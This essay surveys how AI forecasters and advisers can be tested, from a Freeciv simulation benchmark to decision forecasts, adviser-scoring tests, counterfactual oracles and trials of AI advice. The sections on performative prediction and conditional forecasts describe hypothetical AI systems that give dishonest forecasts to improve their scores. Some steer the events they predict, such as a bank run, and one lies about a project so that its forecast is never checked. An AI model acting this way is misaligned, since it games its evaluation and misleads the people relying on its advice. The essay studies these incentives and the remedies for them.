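In a simulated world, researchers can learn long-term outcomes within minutes and rerun the same world with one thing changed. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations found cities, develop technology and fight wars. The forecaster reads a report on a saved game at turn 60, with tables, maps and a history of events. It then answers questions about later turns, such as whether a civilization called the Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The computer plays the rest of the game to find the answers.

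The benchmark has 4,655 yes-or-no questions at seven horizons, from 30 to 210 turns ahead. Another 2,310 questions ask for a range of values, such as how much gold a civilization will have. All of them come from 11 games, and one war can decide many answers, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated questions.

Nine selected models could read the reports well. When Lee and colleagues asked about facts already in them, every model had a Brier score below 0.032. Forecasting was much harder:

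| | 30 turns ahead | 150 turns ahead | 210 turns ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score of the nine models | 0.205 | 0.287 | 0.264 |
| Rank correlation with ForecastBench (30 models) | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.48 |

At the two longer horizons in the table, the nine models did worse on average than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. On the questions about quantities, average error was almost five times as large at 210 turns as at 30. The models also underestimated the risk of bad outcomes. In a related analysis, about half of the civilizations' treasuries ended up below a level that a model had predicted they had only a 10% chance of falling below. Researchers could hardly measure this with real financial crises, because there are too few of them.

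Over all seven horizons, models' scores on the Freeciv questions had a correlation of 0.43 with their scores on ForecastBench's real-world questions. This is some evidence that the two benchmarks measure a common skill. But the correlation with a general index of AI capability was slightly higher, at 0.48, so the common skill may not be specific to forecasting. Knowing how Freeciv works would also raise a model's score on the Freeciv questions without making it better at predicting real politics.

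Lee and colleagues then copied saved games and made one change in each copy, either turning a civilization into a republic or giving it 500 gold. They told the models about the change and scored both the new and original forecasts against what happened in the altered game. The new forecasts scored better on average for all nine models, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

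A model could achieve some of this gain without understanding the consequences of the change. The Komi had 261 gold at turn 60. If they receive 500 more, a model can use simple addition to predict that they are more likely to have over 600 at turn 90. In a more demanding test, researchers would ask the model how much the gift changes the outcome and compare its answer with the difference between the original and altered games. They would need to play each version many times, because chance events can also make two games diverge. Lee and colleagues suggest repeated runs, but to score forecasts against how often an event happens instead of against a single result.

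Lee and colleagues also ran a placebo check on another model, Claude Opus 4.5, by adding a condition that changed nothing. Its Brier score barely changed, from 0.169 without the condition to 0.165 with it. When the condition was that the civilization became a republic, the score rose to 0.360. They conclude that the model responded to the change rather than just to the word "if". But 0.360 is much worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time, so the check doesn't show that the model responded correctly. The worse score also fits poorly with the gains for the other nine models. The altered games may have been harder to predict, in which case Opus 4.5 might have done even worse without knowing about the change.

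Lee and colleagues describe the tests with altered games as demonstrations and say the benchmark can't replace real-world questions. Freeciv is a simplified world with fixed rules, and its computer players follow set strategies, whereas real opponents adapt. The benchmark also lacks a good human comparison so far. In a pilot with ten people and 24 questions, the group's average forecast was about as accurate as spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

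### Learning of an event and bringing it about

In the altered games, the researchers made the civilization a republic. In an ordinary game, a civilization might become a republic because it was already doing well, so the change of government would be a sign of success as well as a possible cause. Statisticians write P(B | A) for the probability of B on learning that A has happened, and P(B | do(A)) for the probability of B if someone brings A about, which is the one decision makers usually need.

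FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* shows how much a forecast conditional on a law passing can differ from an estimate of the law's effect. The company asked Claude Opus 5 how likely an AI disaster causing more than $1 billion in damage was. The model gave 62% if the United States passed a law before the end of 2026 pausing the training of the most advanced AI systems, and 8% if it did not. It attributed the higher risk to what would have led to the law, rather than to the law itself. It gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing, and reasoned that if the law did pass, some shock had probably forced politicians to act and would also make a disaster more likely.

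These figures are compatible with a law that makes people safer. Suppose the chances are as follows:

| | Shock (3% chance) | No shock (97% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Law passes | 50% | 0% |
| Disaster without the law | 70% | 7% |
| Disaster with the law | 62% | 6% |

The law has a 1.5% chance of passing and would pass only after a shock, so the risk if it passes is 62%. If it doesn't pass, there was probably no shock, and the risk is (1.5% × 70% + 97% × 7%)/98.5%, or 8%. But if someone could pass the law whether or not there was a shock, the risk would be 3% × 62% + 97% × 6% = 7.7%. If someone blocked it in every case, the risk would be 8.9%. The law therefore lowers the risk by 1.2 points, although the model's conditional forecasts of 62% and 8% make passing it look nearly eight times as dangerous as not passing it.

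The 62% figure is right for an investor who learns that the law has passed, but badly misleading for a senator deciding how to vote. Ordinary scoring can't correct this mistake, because 62% is a good answer to the question as asked. Nobody could learn what the law does without a shock from this imaginary world's records either, because the law never passes there without one.

### Decision forecasts

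FutureSearch sells what it calls decision forecasts, which are meant to estimate what a choice will cause. It says that four conditions must hold:

- A specific person is making the decision.
- That person gives the forecaster the relevant context.
- The decision will come soon.
- The decision is hard to reverse.

FutureSearch gives its usual AI forecaster extra instructions to imagine being in the room with the decision maker, treat each option as a separate hypothetical, and count other people's reactions, such as other donors giving because of a grant. A vote in Congress doesn't meet the conditions, and FutureSearch acknowledges that it has not fixed the problem in the pause law example.

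The second condition matters most for separating cause from correlation. Suppose a donor funds only the applicants she privately trusts, who succeed 60% of the time with or without her money, while the others succeed 20% of the time. A forecaster who doesn't know whom she trusts will find that applicants with a grant have a 40-point higher chance of success. The gap disappears once the forecaster knows. Evaluators make the same assumption when they adjust hospital records for the reasons behind each treatment, and in both cases nobody can check that all the reasons are included. FutureSearch says its approach is "not grounded in theory but in practice", so the case for it depends on evidence that the forecasts are right.

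That evidence doesn't exist yet. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* applies the method to 18 proposals for AI safety work, at three levels of funding each. For example, it gives the campaign group ControlAI a 39% chance of getting 250 members of parliaments outside the United States to sign its statements if the donor gives nothing, and a 70% chance if the donor gives $1 million. The outcomes will be known at the end of 2028, but only for the level of funding each proposal actually receives. If the donor gives ControlAI nothing, only the 39% forecast can be scored.

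FutureSearch bases its confidence on its forecaster's record on other questions. In the study by Liptay and colleagues at the company, its best system had a Brier score of 0.119, against 0.130 for the best single model. On a newer set of 2,386 past questions, FutureSearch ranks its own system first with 0.116. Both benchmarks are the company's own, but even an independent one of this kind wouldn't show that the system can estimate the effect of an action. Suppose FutureSearch's forecaster and a second one both give ControlAI a 39% chance without the grant, but FutureSearch's expects the grant to add 31 percentage points and the other expects it to make no difference. If the donor doesn't make the grant, both forecasters get the same score.

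The company also compared its forecasts for three proposals with those of Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic. For a project at the GPAI Policy Lab, FutureSearch gave an 11% chance of success without the donation and Claude gave 28%. That 17-point difference is larger than the 16 points FutureSearch expected full funding to add. Claude found favourable evidence that FutureSearch's system missed, but it also accepted ControlAI's own count of its supporters too readily. Both systems had the same instructions about decisions, so the comparison couldn't show whether those instructions help.

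A randomized trial could test the forecasts, but it would have to be large. FutureSearch expects full funding to raise the average chance of success across the 18 proposals from 33% to 47%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size, a funder would need to randomly assign about 180 proposals to receive a grant and 180 to go without. The trial would check only the average effect, but a donor choosing between proposals needs to know which ones would benefit most.

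Researchers could get an answer sooner by asking the system to predict the unpublished results of randomized trials that have already finished. The system would forecast the outcome in each group twice, once with the extra instructions and once without. When the results came out, researchers could check which set of forecasts better predicted the difference between the groups. They could make the same comparison within a day using altered Freeciv games, though only for decisions inside the game.

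## Testing AI advisers

A recommendation is harder to score than a forecast. As with decision forecasts, nobody sees the result of an option the decision-maker rejects. If a donor follows an AI system's advice to fund a project and the project succeeds, the donor still doesn't know whether another project would have done better.

Some advice doesn't have this problem. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes scoring a recommendation by using a fact that the decision doesn't affect to work out what following the recommendation would have been worth. Advice to take an umbrella was right if it rained, whether or not the listener took one. A small investor who rejected advice to buy a share can check it the same way, because the purchase would hardly have moved the price. But settling a strike or treating a patient changes the outcome, so advice on such decisions can't be scored this way.

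### A decision-maker and a rival adviser

In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) asks whether the public can work out who is better informed, a decision-maker or a rival adviser. One of them knows everything the other knows and more. His main example is a government and its opposition, but the two could also be AI systems. In each round, both name an option. Only the decision-maker's choice takes effect, and the public sees only its result.

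If the adviser and the decision-maker each name only the option they think best, the record may not show which of them is better informed. Babichenko constructs two situations that produce identical records, one in which the decision-maker is better informed and one in which the adviser is. In both, the two agree on a safe option a third of the time and on a risky one a third of the time. In the remaining third, the adviser recommends the risky option but the decision-maker chooses the safe one, so nobody sees how the risky option would have turned out.

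He then assumes that each side cares only about being picked as the better informed. The public uses a scoring test that turns each round's two choices and visible result into a number. The decision-maker wins if the average score is positive, and the adviser wins if it is negative.

This kind of test works if the decision-maker and the adviser choose at the same time. With two options, the score is the value of the result if their choices match and the negative of that value if they differ, so the decision-maker tries to match the adviser's choice and the adviser tries to avoid a match. The decision-maker wins ties.

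For example, one option might be worth 3 points and the other 1, with the better one changing at random from round to round. A decision-maker who knows which is better can choose it a quarter of the time and break even on average, whatever the adviser does. The expected score is ¼ × 3 − ¾ × 1 = 0 if the adviser names the better option, and −¼ × 3 + ¾ × 1 = 0 if it names the worse one. If only the adviser knows which is better, it can always name the worse option. A decision-maker who tosses a coin then loses 3 points half the time and gains 1 point half the time, an average loss of 1, and no other strategy does better.

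Passing this test is bad for everyone else. The informed decision-maker gets an average result of 1.5, compared with 2 from tossing a coin and 3 from always choosing the better option. Babichenko proves that with two options, no scoring test that identifies the better-informed decision-maker can guarantee more than half of the best achievable welfare.

As an extreme case, suppose a safe option is worth 100 and a risky one is worth either 1 or 1,000,000. The safe option is far better if the chance of the million is zero, but if the chance is 1%, the risky option is worth about 10,000 on average. Expected scores change only gradually with that chance, so the decision-maker's behaviour can hardly change between 0% and 1%. If she takes the risky option more than half the time when the chance is 1%, she also takes it about half the time when the chance is zero.

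A more complicated test avoids this limit. The public could use the matching game only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and reward good results in all the others. The matching game would then spoil only 1,000 of the first million rounds. This might suit an AI system that makes thousands of routine decisions a day, but a government would never make enough comparable decisions.

### Why the order of moves matters

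An opposition usually responds to what the government has done. Babichenko proves that when one side sees the other's choice before making its own, no scoring test can in general identify which side is better informed. The exception is when one option has a known result and the adviser speaks first.

Suppose rejecting a project is worth 2, and accepting it is worth 3 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails. Success and failure are equally likely. The adviser recommends accepting or rejecting, and then the decision-maker chooses. The decision-maker scores 0 for rejecting the project. For accepting it, the decision-maker scores +1 if the advice was wrong and −1 if it was right. The adviser wins ties.

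If only the adviser knows which projects will succeed, its advice is always right. The decision-maker then loses a point for every project she accepts, so her best strategy is to reject them all. That leaves the score tied, and the adviser wins ties. If only the decision-maker knows, she can gain half a point a round by accepting only the projects on which the advice is wrong. Here too, the winning strategy can be harmful, because if the adviser recommended every project, she would accept only those that fail.

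The test fails if the decision-maker acts first. If she rejects a project that would have succeeded, an adviser who knows this can object but can't prove it, and a critic who knows nothing about the project can make the same objection.

Babichenko proves this for a wider range of tests than scoring tests. Suppose the decision-maker has information that is right three-quarters of the time and uses it as well as possible. She accepts half the projects, and three-quarters of those succeed. A well-informed adviser would know which quarter of the rejected projects would have succeeded, but an ignorant one can object to a random quarter and the public record will look the same, because no one sees how rejected projects would have turned out. This is a good reason to record an AI system's advice before anyone makes the decision.

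The easiest remedy is to ask both sides to forecast the result of the option the decision-maker chooses. The public can compare their squared errors, and the better-informed side will have the smaller error in the long run. But Babichenko's model assumes that one side has all the information the other has. If two AI systems each have information the other lacks, the one that better predicts the results of chosen options may still be worse at judging the rejected ones.

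### When accuracy rewards steering

When forecasts affect outcomes, a system may score best with a forecast it has reason to think false, as the agency that rated banks did by reporting 0 or 1. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls a forecast honest if it matches the forecaster's belief about what will happen once the forecast is out. The paper shows that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never honest.

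For the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, the best forecast p satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½),

unless it is 0 or 1. Here f(p) is the probability that results from the forecast, and f′(p) is how strongly the forecast influences it. Suppose each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the true probability by 0.2 points, and the only honest forecast is 80%. The best-scoring forecast is then 90%, which makes the true probability 82%. Its expected score is 0.154, slightly better than the honest forecast's 0.160.

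Influence can also decide between very different futures. In one of the paper's examples, a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers respond so that the probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

| Forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
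| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

There are three honest forecasts, but the best score comes from forecasting 100% and making a run almost certain.

The errors weren't small in the paper's simulations either. Across 948 randomly generated cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. A forecast that overstates one outcome's probability by 7 percentage points and understates another's by 7 is off by about that distance.

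For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that make the highest-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honest, provided there is a limit on how strongly forecasts influence outcomes. These rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. The paper compares this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. No proper scoring rule can bring the highest-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honest when there are three or more possible outcomes.

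Retraining a system on the outcomes of its earlier forecasts can lead it to make an honest forecast. In the bank example, a system that starts below 60% would settle at 10%, and one that starts above 60% would settle at 90%. Both forecasts are honest, and the system isn't choosing between them to improve its score. But the bank's chance of surviving then depends on the system's initial forecast.

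### Forecasts for each option

An adviser can avoid some of these difficulties by forecasting what will happen under each possible action. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of COVID-19. If a forecast of many infections leads to social distancing that prevents them, there may be no single forecast that would come true. A forecast of many infections without distancing and few with it can still be correct, as long as it affects infections only through the decision about distancing.

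Conditional forecasts, however, can reward an adviser for lying. Suppose project A would succeed 60% of the time and project B 10% of the time, and a manager picks whichever has the higher forecast. An honest adviser leads the manager to A and gets an expected Brier score of 0.24. If the adviser falsely gives A a 5% chance, the manager picks B, so the forecast for A is never tested, and the accurate 10% forecast for B gets a better expected score of 0.09.

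One remedy is for the manager to choose partly at random. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) describes dividing the score by the probability that the chosen action had of being chosen. If the manager picks the favourite 90% of the time and the other project 10% of the time, the honest adviser's expected score, where lower is better, is 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, while the false forecast for A raises it to 0.63. The success rate falls from 60% to 55% because the manager sometimes picks the worse project. *Beyond Self-Resolution* explains that this kind of guarantee requires every action to have some chance of being chosen, which few governments would accept if one of the actions were starting a war.

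*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes making several advisers compete, so that each gains only what the others lose. If two advisers both steer the manager to B, they score equally and neither gains, but if one instead gives the true 60% for A and the manager tries A, that adviser wins. Hudson proves that this competition removes the incentive to influence the choice, and in simple simulations it could also train away manipulation that a system had already learned. Competition can't correct a mistake that all the advisers share, such as a belief that A is hopeless.

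The manager could also reward the adviser for the project's success. Boeken and colleagues prove that adding a suitably scaled accuracy score to this reward can encourage correct forecasts while keeping the adviser's interests in line with the manager's, provided the forecasts affect the outcome only through the decision. This method requires the manager to put a number on success. It also gives an AI adviser a stake in the outcome, which people who want a system that only answers questions were trying to avoid.

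### An oracle that nobody reads

AI safety researchers call a system that only answers questions an oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worried that a very capable one could manipulate people through its answers. Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads what it wrote. After each answer, a random draw decides, with a small probability, to hide it. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answer. If people do read the answer, the reward is zero. The reward is therefore

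R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the answer o is hidden and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, and S is a proper score. The oracle can't gain by influencing readers, so its best answer is what it expects to happen if nobody reads it. That suits warnings, which are most useful when people read them and prevent the harm.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 imaginary companies. When people read a profit forecast, the actual profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The oracle learned to predict profits almost perfectly when nobody read its forecasts, but its public forecasts were still wrong.

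Rewarding an oracle only for answers that nobody reads resembles using a hospital's randomized hold-out set, since both supply outcomes that the prediction didn't affect. But a hospital can also measure the model's effect by comparing these outcomes with those of patients whose doctors saw the scores. The oracle's reward excludes the cases in which people read the answer. An evaluator who recorded them anyway could compare the outcome of 7.8 when the forecast was published with 6 when it wasn't, and find that publishing it had added 1.8.

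In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Rubi and Johannes object that hiding answers is slow and expensive, and that people who need an answer will probably ask again in different words. Armstrong and O'Rourke had warned against asking again, because an oracle that predicts a second oracle will answer the same question is no longer predicting a world without forecasts.

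Two companies with separate oracles would have the same problem even if nobody repeated a question. Each oracle would forecast as if its own answer were hidden but people had read the other's. In the profit example, if one forecasts 6, the other should forecast 7.8, the first should then forecast 8.88, and so on up to 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast that the design was supposed to avoid.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are hidden only inside the system's model of the world. People would always get a real answer, but they would depend on that model being right about a situation they never create.

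The counterfactual oracle is also better suited to forecasts than to advice. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if someone tries the treatment when the answer is hidden. For choosing between research projects, they suggest an oracle that can only pick from a list. The funder pays for its choice and for another project drawn at random, then rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice did. If its choices succeeded 60% of the time and the random ones 30%, about 40 of each would usually be enough to detect the difference. The comparison would show that the oracle picks better than chance, but not that it picks better than the funder or that its projects needed the money.

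### Trials of access to AI advice

In most practical settings, a test of an AI adviser should measure whether people do better with it than without it. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, argue that an adviser's value is its improvement on what the person would have decided alone, minus the time and effort of dealing with the advice. Suppose a doctor is wrong in 10 of 100 cases. A system with 90% accuracy that is wrong in the same 10 cases would prevent none of these mistakes, while one with only 70% accuracy could prevent all 10 if it is right in those cases and gives advice only there.

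Researchers can measure how an AI adviser affects people's forecasts by giving a random half of them access to it. *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared three groups, with 991 people in total answering six forecasting questions. One group had an assistant instructed to follow the habits of expert forecasters, and another had an assistant instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had a less advanced model that gave no forecasts.

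Both assistants improved accuracy, by between 24% and 28%. In an unplanned analysis that left out one unusual question, the improvement was 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the poor one. So a gain over the control group doesn't show that the advice was sound. People may have ignored the poor assistant's numbers and used its facts, or flawed forecasts from a stronger model may still have been more accurate than their own. Including a deliberately bad adviser shows how much of the improvement depends on the quality of the advice.

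People's willingness to follow advice is an even weaker guide. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either a personal problem or their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, compared with 60% of those who had discussed hobbies. The personal advice had no lasting effect on well-being compared with the hobby conversations. The trial can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none.

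People may prefer an adviser whose advice doesn't change their decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They preferred advice from ChatGPT to advice from another person, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave.

An average can also hide opposite effects. In a five-month study of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group access to a business assistant based on GPT-4. Their paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenues and profits. Businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those that had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two groups asked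 similar questions and got similar advice but acted on different parts of it, so a reviewer who read only the conversations would probably have missed the difference in results.

Advice can change decisions without making it clear whether they improved. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered patients at a Chinese hospital a chatbot before their appointments, in a trial covering more than 10,000 visits. The chatbot attached warnings to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 95% of the time. Only 17% of patients used it. Even so, the share of visits with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share with a test rose by 2.7 points from 23%.

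An evaluator who scored the chatbot by whether doctors later ordered the tests it recommended would have given it credit for tests ordered because of its advice. Chen and colleagues found no sign of worse health in the following two weeks but did not try to judge whether patients were better off. Some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary, but others may have been needed.

Trials that measure health outcomes need many patients. In Kenya, researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who do much of the work of doctors there, to use patient records with or without an AI system that commented on their notes. According to epocrates, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, and chance could easily explain the difference. Reviewers who didn't know which group a note came from found better diagnoses and treatment plans in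 the AI group. The trial had 9,691 patients, but so few treatments failed that it could reliably have detected only a drop of about a third or more in the failure rate, so the better plans may have helped a few patients or none.

### Judging strategic advice without outcomes

Researchers cannot randomize whether a government accepts a particular ceasefire. They can instead judge an AI's advice on the decision by reviewing its reasoning, asking a later and stronger AI system to assess it, or checking whether several advisers agree.

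Reviewing an adviser's reasoning separates good advice from good luck, since a plan with a 70% chance of success can still fail and a reckless plan sometimes works. Before anyone acts on the advice, reviewers can find a false assumption or an option the adviser never considered. But advice can read well without being better. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked AI advice above the most popular Reddit replies, including for effectiveness, but they were judging how effective the advice looked.

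*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared the assessments of doctors who read patients' notes with those of doctors who could see the patients. At two Nigerian clinics, health workers wrote a care plan for each patient and could then revise it after feedback from an AI system. The workers changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry. Academic doctors who later read the notes preferred the revised plans. Doctors at the clinics, who assessed both versions without knowing which was which, saw little or no improvement.

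Abaluck and colleagues also ran laboratory tests. The AI feedback had prevented some unnecessary malaria tests. It had also led to more tests for anaemia and urinary infections, but these did not find significantly more cases. The feedback may have improved the notes more than the patients' care. Reviewers of strategic advice are usually in the same position as the academic doctors, because they have little beyond the adviser's account of the situation. They would do better if they could check the facts themselves.

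By 2036, an AI judge might be able to read archives that are secret today and compare the adviser's claims about the other side's intentions with that side's actual plans. It could also examine thousands of old recommendations and find patterns that human reviewers don't have time to look for. Advice stored today could therefore become easier to evaluate, even if nobody followed it.

The archives won't show what would have happened after a different decision. An AI judge that knows how the war ended may also find the ending obvious, as the experts who reviewed cardiac arrest cases may have done. The AI should therefore judge whether the advice was reasonable using only what the adviser could have known, and separately judge whether it was right using the full record.

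A stronger judge may still share the adviser's errors, especially if developers trained both on similar data. A high accuracy figure also does not always mean that a judge predicts consequences well. Luettgau and colleagues trained a small model to recognize harmful advice. It separated clearly safe from clearly harmful advice with 96% accuracy, but its accuracy was 70% on a five-level scale of harm. Both figures measure agreement with the opinions of clinicians, coaches and counsellors. The unpublished trial results that could test decision forecasts would also be a harder test for a judge of strategic advice.

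Agreement among advisers is the easiest evidence to collect, and it can be strong. If five advisers each choose correctly between two options 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. When all five agree, they are right nearly 99% of the time.

AI systems that have learned from the same texts are unlikely to judge independently. If each of the five advisers is still right 70% of the time, but they effectively repeat one shared opinion half the time and judge independently otherwise, a unanimous recommendation is now right only 74% of the time. Rewarding agreement would make this worse, because an adviser who knew something the others didn't would lose points for mentioning it. Evaluators can measure how often the advisers make the same mistake on questions with known answers, but advisers that err independently about elections may still make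 the same mistakes about wars.
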